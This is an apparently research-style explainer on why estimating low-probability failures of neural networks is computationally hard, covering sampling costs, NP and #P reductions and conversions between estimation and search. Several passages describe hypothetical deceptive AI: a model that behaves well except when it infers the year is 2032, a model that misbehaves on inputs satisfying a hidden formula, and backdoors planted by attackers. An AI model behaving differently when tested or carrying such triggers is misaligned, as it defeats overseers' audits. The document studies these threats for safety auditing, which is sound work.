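# The computational hardness of estimating low-probability behaviors in neural networks

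## What it means to estimate, find or rule out a rare behavior

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs on example inputs are good. Training controls what a network does on average, but has much weaker control over what it does on inputs too unusual to come up in training. A network that performs very well on average may still produce a disastrous output on one input in a trillion. Low-probability estimation is the problem of working out how often that happens when running the network a trillion times is impractical. Researchers in simulation, formal verification and AI safety have all worked on it. The underlying theoretical question is whether estimating the probability of a rare failure is as computationally hard as finding an input that triggers it.

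### The quantity to estimate

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem with three objects. There is a network M, which turns an input x into an output M(x). There is an input distribution D, which fixes how likely each input is. And there is a detector C, which returns 1 if an output shows the target behavior (the precisely defined property of interest) and 0 if it does not. The wanted quantity is

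p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

An input x is a failing input if C(M(x)) = 1, so p is the total probability that D assigns to failing inputs. A very small p is a tail probability.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, M is a small language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), D produces strings of random tokens, and C checks whether M ranks one chosen token first. This C is deliberately simple, but the definition also allows more complex ones. To formalize "M writes buggy code", they suggest giving M's code to GPT-4, asking whether it contains bugs, and setting C to 1 when the reply ends in yes. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, considers an AI engineering assistant. In that example, D covers project descriptions, and C flags any suggestion that would cause large-scale harm. C might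 be a weaker but trusted AI system with plenty of time to examine each suggestion.

Specifying D takes work, because there is no formula for the distribution of prompts that people type. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to construct an explicit, reproducible distribution over prompts. They then estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 severely overuse computing resources on prompts from that distribution. A different D would give different estimates.

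The definition treats M as deterministic, but chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same work, Hilton counts the random bits as part of the input, which makes M deterministic without changing the rest of the definition.

### What sampling costs

The obvious method is to draw N inputs from D, run the network on each, and report the fraction that fail. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which reaches about 63 percent at N = 1/p, or ten billion runs for p = 10^-10. Even then, one failure gives a poor estimate of p. The standard deviation of the fraction divided by its mean, p, is roughly 1/√(Np), so estimating p to within 10 percent takes about 100/p runs, or a trillion in this example. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives this ratio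 as the reason plain sampling is so inefficient for rare events.

With fewer than about 1/p runs, sampling does worse than not looking at all, at least by the usual measure of mean squared error. Each run yields 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N, and because the average is right in expectation, that variance is also its mean squared error. Someone who always answers "zero" is off by exactly p, for a squared error of p². Sampling is the worse of the two whenever

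p(1 − p)/N > p², that is, whenever N < 1/p − 1.

If a model fails with probability p = 10^-10, estimating p from a billion sampled runs gives a mean squared error of about 10^-19, ten times that of always answering zero. About nine times in ten, the sample contains no failures and the estimate is also zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 10^-9, or ten times p.

Wu and Hilton designed their test around this gap. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model and chose behaviors with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, having established the true values with about four billion runs. With only 65,536 runs, plain sampling almost always returns zero, as it would for a behavior of probability 10^-20. Importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that favors failing inputs and then corrects for the bias, can estimate much smaller probabilities with the same number of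 runs, but it still has to sample some failing inputs.

### Four tasks on one formula

People who worry about rare failures may want any of four different things, and a small example from the Alignment Research Center keeps them apart. Take five variables, each true or false, and the formula

(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5).

Let M be a small network that reads the five values and outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Let C return that output unchanged, and let D be the uniform distribution over all 32 assignments. The failing inputs are then exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula.

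Search means producing a failing input. Setting x1 to true and every other variable to false gives one, as checking the three clauses confirms.

Deciding whether a failing input exists requires only a yes or no answer. The assignment just given shows that the answer here is yes. If there were no failing input, a single assignment could not prove it, and a proof would have to account for all 32.

Estimating means saying how common failing inputs are. Twenty of the 32 assignments satisfy the formula, so p = 0.625.

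Certifying means proving that p does not exceed some bound, and this can take less than a full count. Each clause is false on exactly four assignments, because falsifying it fixes three variables and leaves two free. No two clauses can be false together, because they would need opposite values of some variable. The first two clauses therefore rule out eight of the 32 assignments, which proves that p is at most 0.75. A tighter bound requires the third clause.

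On 32 assignments all four tasks are trivial. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90 assignments, and solving one task may not solve the others. Finding one satisfying assignment proves that failing inputs exist but tells us almost nothing else about p. A long search that finds no satisfying assignment does not prove that there are none. An estimate that p is 10^-40 does not identify a failing input. A certificate that p is below one in a million still allows about 10^84 failing inputs, and ruling them out entirely requires a certificate that p is below 2^-300.

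Sampling can certify a bound on p only statistically. If 3/b runs produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that p is below b, and for b = 10^-10 that takes thirty billion runs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute upper and lower bounds on p that hold with certainty. Their algorithm divides the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output over each one. If the bounds show that a whole box is safe or that all of it fails, the algorithm counts the box's probability accordingly; otherwise it splits the box and repeats the process. On a standard benchmark, a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. However, the number of boxes can grow very rapidly with the number of input dimensions, and a language model's prompt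 has many dimensions.

### Additive and relative error

Suppose the true probability is 10^-10 and someone reports 10^-20. The additive error, the difference between the two numbers, is just under 10^-10 and looks negligible. The relative error, the factor between them, is ten billion. A system that answers two billion queries a day would fail about every five days at the true probability, but only every 137 million years at the reported one.

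Estimating a behavior's probability p with small additive error takes relatively few samples. The standard deviation of an average over N runs never exceeds 1/(2√N), whatever p is, so 10,000 runs bring it down to at most 0.005. For rare behaviors this accuracy is uninformative, because an estimate of zero also achieves it. Bounding the relative error is a stricter standard. In the definition that *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) gives for counting problems, an algorithm approximates a quantity f within a factor α, for α below 1, if its answer always lies between αf and f/α. The answer must therefore be zero exactly when f is zero. An estimator that meets this standard on every network can thus distinguish a network with no failing inputs from a network with one, which hints at why the standard may be so hard to meet.

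Wu and Hilton score an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. Reporting 10^-20 when the truth is 10^-10 gives a loss of about ten billion, while reporting 10^-10 when the truth is 10^-20 gives about 22. This asymmetry suits a safety audit, where an underestimate hides a real danger and an overestimate raises a false alarm. However, the loss has no finite value when the estimate is zero, which weak methods often return. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

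### NP, #P and reductions

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Trying every true/false assignment to a formula's variables is not efficient, because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have a certificate that an efficient program can check. One example is deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, where the assignment itself is the certificate. Proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment means ruling out every assignment, and most theorists doubt that short proofs of this always exist.

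A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem X reduces to problem Y, any efficient algorithm for Y also solves X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes how Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that the satisfiability problem is NP-complete. This is true even for formulas with three variables per clause, like the one above. An efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP efficiently, but nobody has found one despite decades of effort. NP-hardness describes the worst case. If some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm, as nearly everyone expects, then no efficient algorithm can handle every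 formula, though many individual formulas are easy.

*The Complexity of Computing the Permanent* (Valiant, 1979) introduced #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems of counting certificates. When all 2^n assignments are equally likely, p is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so computing p exactly is equivalent to counting them. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, since anyone who has the count can see whether it is zero. It can be much harder. Arora and Barak give the example of cycles in a directed graph. A simple algorithm can quickly tell whether there are any, but an efficient algorithm for counting them would yield efficient algorithms for all of NP.

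These classifications carry over to neural networks. Guy Katz and colleagues had proved that deciding whether a network has a failing input is NP-complete. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) builds on that proof to show that counting the failing inputs is #P-complete, meaning as hard as anything in #P. The paper's exact method repeatedly splits the input space in two until each piece contains only failing inputs or none. On a toy network with two inputs, it found 8,951 failing points on a grid of 10,201, but it can't handle even moderately large networks. A safety audit doesn't need an exact count, though, and the open question is how hard it is to make a rough estimate for the networks that training produces.

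### Why the number matters when no failing input is known

Estimating a tiny failure probability is useful even when testers have found no failing input, partly because a deployed model may answer a huge number of queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produce one harmful output a day on average. They also put 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them when it answered each request once, with its most likely wording. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, it complied at least once for 74 percent of the requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe that a model can look safe in a small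 beta test and then reveal dangerous information over billions of requests.

Inputs also change between testing and use. Wu and Hilton care about tiny probabilities mainly because a shift in the input distribution can make them large, especially when an adversary chooses the inputs.

The hardest case is a network that behaves differently when it is being tested. Hilton imagines one that infers the current year from its input and behaves well unless the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior, testers would have to write convincing fake news articles from 2032. One implausible detail, such as the name of the president, could reveal the test. With a good estimator, they could instead randomize every detail they are unsure of. A tiny fraction of the resulting articles would be convincing, and the estimator could detect the danger without anyone having to identify those articles.

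This only works if D gives the dangerous inputs some probability. The Alignment Research Center describes a system that predicts it will meet a particular input after its release, which the testers don't know about and can't construct. D may give that input no probability, and then even a perfect estimate of p would not include the risk from it.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to estimate the probability of a rare behavior. Some hold that estimation is as hard as search, so nobody can reliably measure how often a behavior occurs without also being able to trigger it. Others hold that estimation can be far easier, because the behavior's frequency can be inferred from the network's structure even when no one can find an input that causes it. A third group accepts that accurate estimates are out of reach in general, but argues that a weaker guarantee is achievable and is enough to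 tell dangerous networks from safe ones.

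## Why estimation is as hard as search for worst-case networks

A short proof supports the view that estimation is as hard as search. For any formula whose clauses contain three variables each, we can build a small network that fails on exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, without knowing whether any exist. An estimator that works on every network must work on this one, so we could use its estimate to determine whether the formula has a satisfying assignment. That question is NP-complete, so an efficient estimator would give every problem in NP an efficient algorithm. This would mean P = NP, which nearly all theorists expect to be false.

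### Building a formula into a network

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant. It outputs the total t if t is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not x" has the value 1 − x. An assignment violates the clause (x1 or not x3 or x4) when all three parts are 0. The unit

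ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x3) − x4) = ReLU(x3 − x1 − x4)

then outputs 1. If one part is true, the total inside the ReLU is 0. If more parts are true, the total is negative, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The unit therefore outputs 1 when the assignment violates the clause and 0 when it does not.

The formula (x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5) needs three such units and an output unit:

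v1 = ReLU(x3 − x1 − x4)

v2 = ReLU(x2 + x5 − x3 − 1)

v3 = ReLU(x4 − x2 − x5)

y = ReLU(1 − v1 − v2 − v3)

Setting x1 to 1 and the other variables to 0 makes the totals inside the clause units −1, −1 and 0, so all three units output 0 and y is 1. Setting only x3 to 1 makes the totals 1, −2 and 0, so v1 is 1 and y is 0. Over all 32 assignments, y is 1 on exactly the 20 that satisfy the formula, so p is again 0.625.

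The same recipe turns a formula with m clauses into a network with m + 1 ReLUs. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every added constant is an integer from −2 to 1. A formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses becomes a network of 1,201 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards. A program can build the network in one pass through the formula.

### From an estimate to a yes or no

Suppose an efficient algorithm takes any network and returns an estimate q of the probability p with bounded relative error, meaning αp ≤ q ≤ p/α for some fixed α between 0 and 1. We run it on the network for a formula with n variables, with D uniform over the 2^n assignments.

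If the formula has no satisfying assignment, then p = 0. Both bounds are zero, so q = 0.

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, then p is at least 2^-n, so q is at least α × 2^-n, which is positive.

Checking whether q is zero therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The argument works for both α = 0.99 and α = 10^-100, so providing even an extremely loose relative guarantee is NP-hard. Repeated calls to the estimator would also find a satisfying assignment, so it could replace search. If the estimator is randomized and breaks its guarantee at most a third of the time, the same argument puts all of NP inside BPP, the class of problems that efficient randomized algorithms solve with an error probability of at most one third. Theorists consider that very unlikely too.

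One might suspect that the proof exploits a technicality. It uses only the difference between zero and almost zero, which hardly matters to a safety audit. But a small change to the network removes this weakness. Add k inputs that do not appear in the formula, and one extra unit,

u = ReLU(sum of all n + k inputs − (n + k) + 1),

which outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Let the network's final output be 1 − ReLU(1 − y − u), which is 1 if either y or u is 1. This network always has at least one failing input, so p is never zero. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is exactly one failing input, and p = 2^-(n+k). If it is satisfiable, each satisfying assignment is a failing input under all 2^k settings of the extra inputs, and p is at least 2^-n. For k = 100, the two cases differ by a factor of at least 10^30. An estimator that is always within a factor of 10^15 of the truth can tell them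 apart, and so decides satisfiability without ever having to recognize a zero.

### Which accuracy targets are hard

Computing p exactly is equivalent to exact counting and therefore as hard as any problem in #P. Estimating p within some fixed factor is less demanding but still NP-hard, and the padded network shows that it remains NP-hard when a larger factor is allowed.

Estimation is easier when the permitted error is additive. The number of sampled runs needed for a given additive error does not depend on the size of the network or on how well the failing inputs are hidden. If the permitted error shrinks as a fixed power of the number of inputs, the number of runs grows only polynomially, so sampling remains efficient in the theoretical sense. The number can still be large in practice. With 300 inputs and a permitted error of 1/300², about 15 billion runs give 95 percent confidence, by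 a standard bound on averages called Hoeffding's inequality.

The problem becomes hard again when the permitted additive error is exponentially small. With n binary inputs, p is always a multiple of 2^-n, so an estimate that is off by less than half of that can be rounded to the exact value. Producing such an estimate is therefore as hard as counting. The problem stays hard if the error shrinks exponentially at a slower rate, such as 2^(-n/10). Adding inputs that the network ignores increases n without changing p, and with enough of them, this error also becomes small enough to recover the exact count by rounding.

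A failure probability of 10^-10 does not fit neatly into this ranking because it is very small but fixed. About a trillion runs will estimate it to within 10 percent on a network of any size, and since a trillion is a constant, this method counts as efficient in complexity theory. The hardness proofs apply when p can shrink exponentially as the network gets more inputs, as it does for a formula with a single satisfying assignment among 2^300. They do not show that estimating a probability of 10^-10 requires a trillion runs, or even a million. The first position is therefore strongest for probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling, and weaker for those that sampling could estimate with an impractical number of runs.

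Often a safety audit only has to determine whether a probability is above or below some threshold. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) analyzed a question of this type about explaining a classifier's output. They fix some input variables at their current values, randomize the others, and ask whether the classification stays the same with probability at least δ, say 95 percent. If it does, the fixed variables largely account for the output. Checking this for one set of variables is PP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. All of the difficulty comes from borderline cases, in which the true probability might miss δ by a single assignment in 2^300. If we know that the probability is either at least δ or at most δ − γ, for some fixed gap γ, sampling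 can determine which. Even with this gap, finding the smallest such set of variables remains NP-hard, as does roughly approximating its size, because the remaining difficulty lies in searching through the possible sets.

### Real-valued inputs and restricted networks

The formula network takes only 0s and 1s as inputs, but most networks accept any real number. If every input is ½, each clause unit computes ReLU(1 − 3/2) = 0, and y is 1 for every formula. A search over real inputs would therefore find this failing input immediately, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. A proof about ordinary networks has to handle values between 0 and 1.

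This problem tripped up an influential early proof. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input for which the input and output satisfy given linear constraints. They reduced satisfiability to this problem with clause units much like those above. To keep each input x close to 0 or 1, they added ReLUs that compute

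max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a tiny ε, and required the result to be at most ε. But Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out that every x between 0 and 1 passes this check. They replaced it with the expression |x − ½| − ½, which two ReLUs can compute and which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the failing input itself as the certificate, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active, meaning that they pass on their total rather than output zero. Given this list, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and linear programming can efficiently find an input that satisfies them or show that none exists. The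 result that Katz and colleagues stated was correct, and it now has a sound proof.

A newer construction also extends the argument about relative error to real inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a network that outputs the number of clauses an assignment satisfies. On any other real input, its output is no higher than on the assignment obtained by rounding each value to 0 or 1. Let m be the number of clauses, and let the detector C flag outputs above m − ½. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds m − 1, so p is zero. If it is satisfiable, some input produces the output m. Because a ReLU network's output changes continuously, a small region around that input also produces outputs above m − ½, so p is positive under a uniform distribution over all inputs between 0 and 1. An estimator with bounded relative error would again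 decide satisfiability.

The hardness result for counting is harder to extend beyond inputs made of 0s and 1s. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting failing inputs is #P-complete by matching satisfying assignments to failing inputs one to one, assuming that each input coordinate is 0 or 1. They suggest that a finer grid of values would also work, but the input with ½ in every coordinate shows that this requires extra units to exclude values between 0 and 1.

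In experiments by Marzari and colleagues, the exact counter took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. A randomized method, CountingProVe, gives lower and upper bounds on the failing fraction with 99 percent confidence. On networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, it took about four hours per network, and its intervals were on average 2.8 percentage points wide. They also ran it on five networks that never violate a safety property. The lower bound was correctly zero each time, but the upper bounds ranged from 2.3 to 2.9 percent. Intervals this wide cannot distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails once in a million runs.

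Restricting the type of network does little to make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants all come from a set of three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. Verification becomes efficient if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of combinations of active and inactive units to check.

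*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification is efficient for networks with one unit per layer but NP-complete with four, where the networks take a single number between 0 and 1 and may have many layers. The hardness proof encodes a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of that number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The network reads the digits one by one and checks the clauses as it goes. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers, which the network needs because its output cannot jump from one value to another. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also finds that verification is NP-complete for networks of width four whose inputs come from a convex region. If only valid encodings count as inputs, *Fractal Gadgets* shows that three units per layer are enough to make verification NP-complete and counting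 #P-complete. Whether the counting result extends to all real inputs is an open question.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) finds that this does not make verification easier. For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that counting is #P-hard. The proof needs only a sequence of length one, on which a recurrent network behaves like a feedforward network.

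### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

The standard objection is that people chose these networks' weights to encode a formula, rather than obtaining them through training. A theorem about the worst possible network does not rule out an estimator that works well on every network anyone will ever deploy.

Practical experience gives this objection some support. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have 300 ReLUs each, so a method that tried every combination of active and inactive units might have to examine 2^300 cases. Their algorithm starts by ignoring the ReLUs' rules, corrects violations as they come up, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to, so it could disregard many of the units. It proved, for instance, that a network would always report no conflict if the other aircraft was far enough away. Similarly, programs that solve satisfiability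 problems often do much better than the worst case.

A defender of the first position can reply that hard networks are not rare cases that depend on perfectly chosen weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests this idea mathematically. An adversary picks a network, and then random noise slightly shifts every weight and constant. This kind of noise removes the hard cases in some other problems. For example, the simplex method for linear programming can be very slow on specially designed inputs, but it is fast on average after noise is added to them.

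Verifying ReLU networks remains hard in the worst case when small random noise is added to their weights. Soltanalian uses the fact that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than 90 percent of the clauses. In the corresponding networks, the highest possible output differs between the two cases by an amount proportional to the number of clauses, m. The combined effect of noise in thousands of weights also grows in proportion to m, but it is very likely to be smaller than this difference if the noise in each weight is small enough. With noise of standard deviation 1/2048 on weights between −1 and 1, the probability that the noise changes the right answer is at most e^(-m/8). So unless NP is contained in BPP, no always-correct verifier can run in polynomial expected time on all such noisy networks.

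The result about verification also applies to estimation. If one input pushes a ReLU network's output above a threshold, so does every input in a small region around it. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of exceeding the threshold is therefore positive exactly when such an input exists. This means an estimator with bounded relative error could serve as a verifier. Random noise does not make the estimator's task easy either.

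This answers the objection that the hard networks are fragile. But an adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added, and a trained network may be far from any such network. Soltanalian says the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

Training could arguably produce a network whose rate of bad behavior is hard to estimate. A capable AI system can check whether an assignment satisfies a formula, since this takes only a few simple steps per clause. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular formula. Estimating how often the model misbehaves then means estimating how many assignments satisfy that formula. More generally, a model's bad behavior could depend on any condition the model can compute, so an estimator with a guarantee for all such models would have to handle every such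 condition. The Center accepts that an accurate estimate is probably infeasible in this example, and hopes instead for estimates good enough to reveal that a model would misbehave deliberately.

An attacker could also plant such a condition on purpose. Wurm analyzes backdoors, which are patterns that make a classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whenever they appear in an input. A network contains a backdoor if some pattern works on all the inputs in question. If the pattern's components come from a fixed set of values, deciding whether such a pattern exists is complete for a class one level above NP, so it is probably harder than finding a single failing input. This is also a worst-case result, and Wurm notes that such a problem may still have easy instances. Cryptography supports a stronger version of the reply, in which the hard cases are typical of the networks an attacker would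 produce.

The theorems don't establish how likely ordinary training is to create conditions like these, which is an empirical question. They show that no efficient method can guarantee accurate estimates for all networks, assuming P ≠ NP. A guarantee for trained networks would therefore have to rely on a property that makes them easier. For verification, a small fixed limit on the number of ReLUs would be enough, but large language models have far too many units for that to help. A more plausible candidate is some regularity that training creates in the weights, which the worst-case theorems don't rule out.

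## Converting an estimator into a search method, and back

A search method can find a failing input by using an estimator on smaller and smaller parts of the input space, and a few hundred estimates can be enough. A different method turns a program that finds failing inputs into one that estimates how common they are. So in the worst case, estimating a probability within a fixed factor is about as hard as finding a failing input. However, both conversions have requirements that practical tools may not meet, and in some restricted families of problems, finding a solution is trivial but estimating the number of solutions is not.

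### From an estimator to a failing input

Suppose the inputs are n-bit strings and D is uniform. The search method splits the inputs by their first bit, estimates the probability of the target behavior within each half, and keeps the half with the larger estimate. It then splits that half by the second bit and continues in the same way until every bit is fixed.

The three-clause formula has 20 satisfying assignments. Setting x1 to 1 leaves 12 of them and setting it to 0 leaves 8, so we keep x1 = 1. Either value of x2 then leaves six, and we choose 0. Either value of x3 leaves three, and we choose 0 again. Setting x4 to 0 leaves two and setting it to 1 leaves one, so we keep x4 = 0. Either value of x5 works, and choosing 0 gives the assignment in which only x1 is true.

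This descent took ten estimates, two for each variable. With 300 variables it would take 600.

The descent needs an estimator with bounded relative error on every restricted distribution it visits, including those where the true probability is zero. However loose the bound, such an estimator returns zero exactly when there are no failing inputs, so the larger estimate always belongs to a half that contains one. An estimator without this guarantee might return 10^-12 for an empty half and 10^-13 for the other, and the descent would then enter the empty half and be unable to recover. Running the network on the final input would reveal the mistake, so a bad estimator can waste time without producing a false discovery.

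A randomized estimator must be run repeatedly for each estimate, because one that fails to meet its guarantee a quarter of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 600 calls. Taking the median of about 90 runs for each estimate reduces the chance of any error in the whole descent to below 1 percent.

A sufficiently precise estimator can guide the descent even if it cannot detect exact zeros. A descent guided by exact values never makes failing inputs rarer, because they are at least as common in the better half as in the two halves combined. If every estimate is within a factor α of the truth, each step multiplies their frequency by at least α², so for α = 0.999, 300 steps lower it by less than a factor of 2. If p is 10^-10, the estimator needs this accuracy only for probabilities above about 5 × 10^-11, as long as its estimates for rarer behaviors never exceed that threshold.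 If each estimate took 65,536 runs of the network, the budget in Wu and Hilton's experiments, the descent would find a failing input after about 39 million runs, while random sampling would need about ten billion. Estimation and search are therefore linked even at probabilities like 10^-10, where the NP-hardness proofs do not apply.

The same procedure works on prompts. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 two-way splits, so constructing a 100-token prompt takes 1,600 splits and 3,200 estimates.

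The hardest condition to meet is accuracy on every restricted distribution. An estimator that works on all networks meets it automatically, because fixing an input of a ReLU network produces another ReLU network. If x1 is 1, for example, the unit ReLU(x3 − x1 − x4) becomes ReLU(x3 − x4 − 1). Computer scientists call a problem self-reducible if fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. But an estimator designed for trained networks on typical inputs may be accurate on D and useless once the first 50 tokens are fixed to a strange string. The descent can then fail, as it does on cryptographic hash functions, where both halves get nearly the same estimate until very few inputs remain.

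### Drawing representative failing inputs

Always keeping the half with the larger estimate finds a failing input, but not necessarily a typical one. To draw one at random, we can instead choose each half with probability proportional to its estimate. With exact counts for the three-clause formula, the assignment in which only x1 is true comes up with probability

12/20 × 6/12 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/20.

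The intermediate counts cancel, so all satisfying assignments are equally likely. If the relative error of each estimate is well below 1/n, the distribution is still close to uniform.

Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, showed that for self-reducible problems, an efficient algorithm for approximate counting gives an efficient algorithm for near-uniform sampling, and vice versa. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 6*, works through both directions for formulas with three variables per clause.

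An algorithm can count satisfying assignments by sampling them. It draws random satisfying assignments and measures the fraction with x1 = 1, which is about 60 percent in the example. It then fixes x1 = 1, draws new samples, measures the fraction with x2 = 0, and continues in the same way for the remaining variables. The product of the five fractions is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.05, and its reciprocal is the count, 20. Following the more common value at each step keeps every fraction near or above one half, so a moderate number of samples is enough to measure each one. This replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones, but it requires a way to draw representative satisfying assignments.

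A counter can be used for near-uniform sampling even if its error factor grows polynomially with the size of the problem. *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (2020) presents this 1988 result by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum. Their sampler takes a random walk through the tree of partial assignments, and because it can move up as well as down, it can undo choices caused by the counter's errors.

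### From a search method to an estimator

Larry Stockmeyer found the standard method for the opposite conversion, building on a hashing idea from Michael Sipser. The method adds random parity constraints to a formula and checks whether any solutions remain. For each constraint, a coin flip for each variable decides whether to include it, and one more flip decides whether the sum of the included variables must be even or odd.

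Each constraint removes about half of the solutions. In the three-clause example, requiring x1 + x3 + x4 to be even keeps 12 of the 20 satisfying assignments, and requiring it to be odd keeps 8. Large sets usually split much more evenly. Any given assignment satisfies a random constraint with probability one half. Two different assignments differ in at least one variable, and the coin flip that decides whether to include that variable also decides whether their sums have the same parity. Whether one assignment satisfies the constraint is therefore independent of whether the other does. If a formula has S solutions, m random constraints therefore leave S/2^m on average, with a variance no larger than that average.

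Suppose a formula has 2^40 solutions. Thirty constraints leave about 1,024, with a standard deviation of at most 32, and 40 constraints leave about one. The chance that no solutions survive 35 constraints is at most about 3 percent, as is the chance that any survive 45. The number of constraints at which the search method stops finding solutions therefore gives the count to within a modest factor, and repeating the process with new constraints makes the estimate more reliable. D does not have to be uniform, because a program that draws inputs from D starts from random bits, and the constraints can apply to those bits.

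Lipton (2009) explains in *Stockmeyer's Approximate Counting Method* that copying a formula makes the estimate of its number of solutions more accurate. If a formula has S solutions, joining seven copies with "and", each with its own variables, gives a formula with S^7 solutions. Estimating S^7 within a factor of 2 and taking the seventh root gives S within a factor of 2^(1/7), or about 10 percent.

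The method needs few searches because it can use binary search, rather than adding constraints one at a time, to find the point at which solutions vanish. For 300 variables, that takes about nine searches per round. Stockmeyer proved that, for n variables, on the order of log n yes-or-no answers are both sufficient and necessary, since the algorithm must distinguish about n possible powers of two. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Model Counting*, proved that a search method that returns an actual solution, even a uniformly random one, barely reduces this number, so seeing a failing input helps with this kind of estimate little more than knowing that one exists.

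Random constraints can also produce representative solutions directly. In *Uniform Generation of NP-witnesses using an NP-oracle*, Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (1998) use a random hash function to divide the solutions into small cells, then choose a cell at random and list its solutions. They pick a random position between 1 and a fixed maximum list length, and return the solution at that position, or nothing if the position is empty. Solutions in crowded and sparse cells are therefore equally likely to be chosen, so any solution the method returns is exactly uniformly distributed.

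These results show that estimating p within a fixed factor on worst-case networks is NP-hard, and that a randomized algorithm can do it efficiently if it can call a solver for NP problems. Exact counting is probably much harder. Trevisan cites a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, which implies that an exact counter could efficiently solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly difficult classes that starts with P and NP.

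### Searching under extra constraints

Stockmeyer's method works only if the search can handle the parity constraints and is right when it reports that no solutions remain. Ordinary red-teaming, in which people or automated tools try to provoke bad behavior, meets neither condition. A red-teamer may know how to make a model misbehave, but not how to do so with a prompt that also satisfies 30 random equations, each involving about half of the prompt's bits. Many such prompts may exist even if the red-teamer finds none. A team with 1,000 prompts that cause bad behavior could expect some of them to satisfy about ten constraints. If the team stopped there, the method would estimate that about 1,000 prompts cause bad behavior, which is just the number the team had already found.

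Programs that solve formulas can take parity constraints, but often perform poorly on them. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) notes that these constraints are fundamentally difficult for resolution, the proof system most of these programs are based on.

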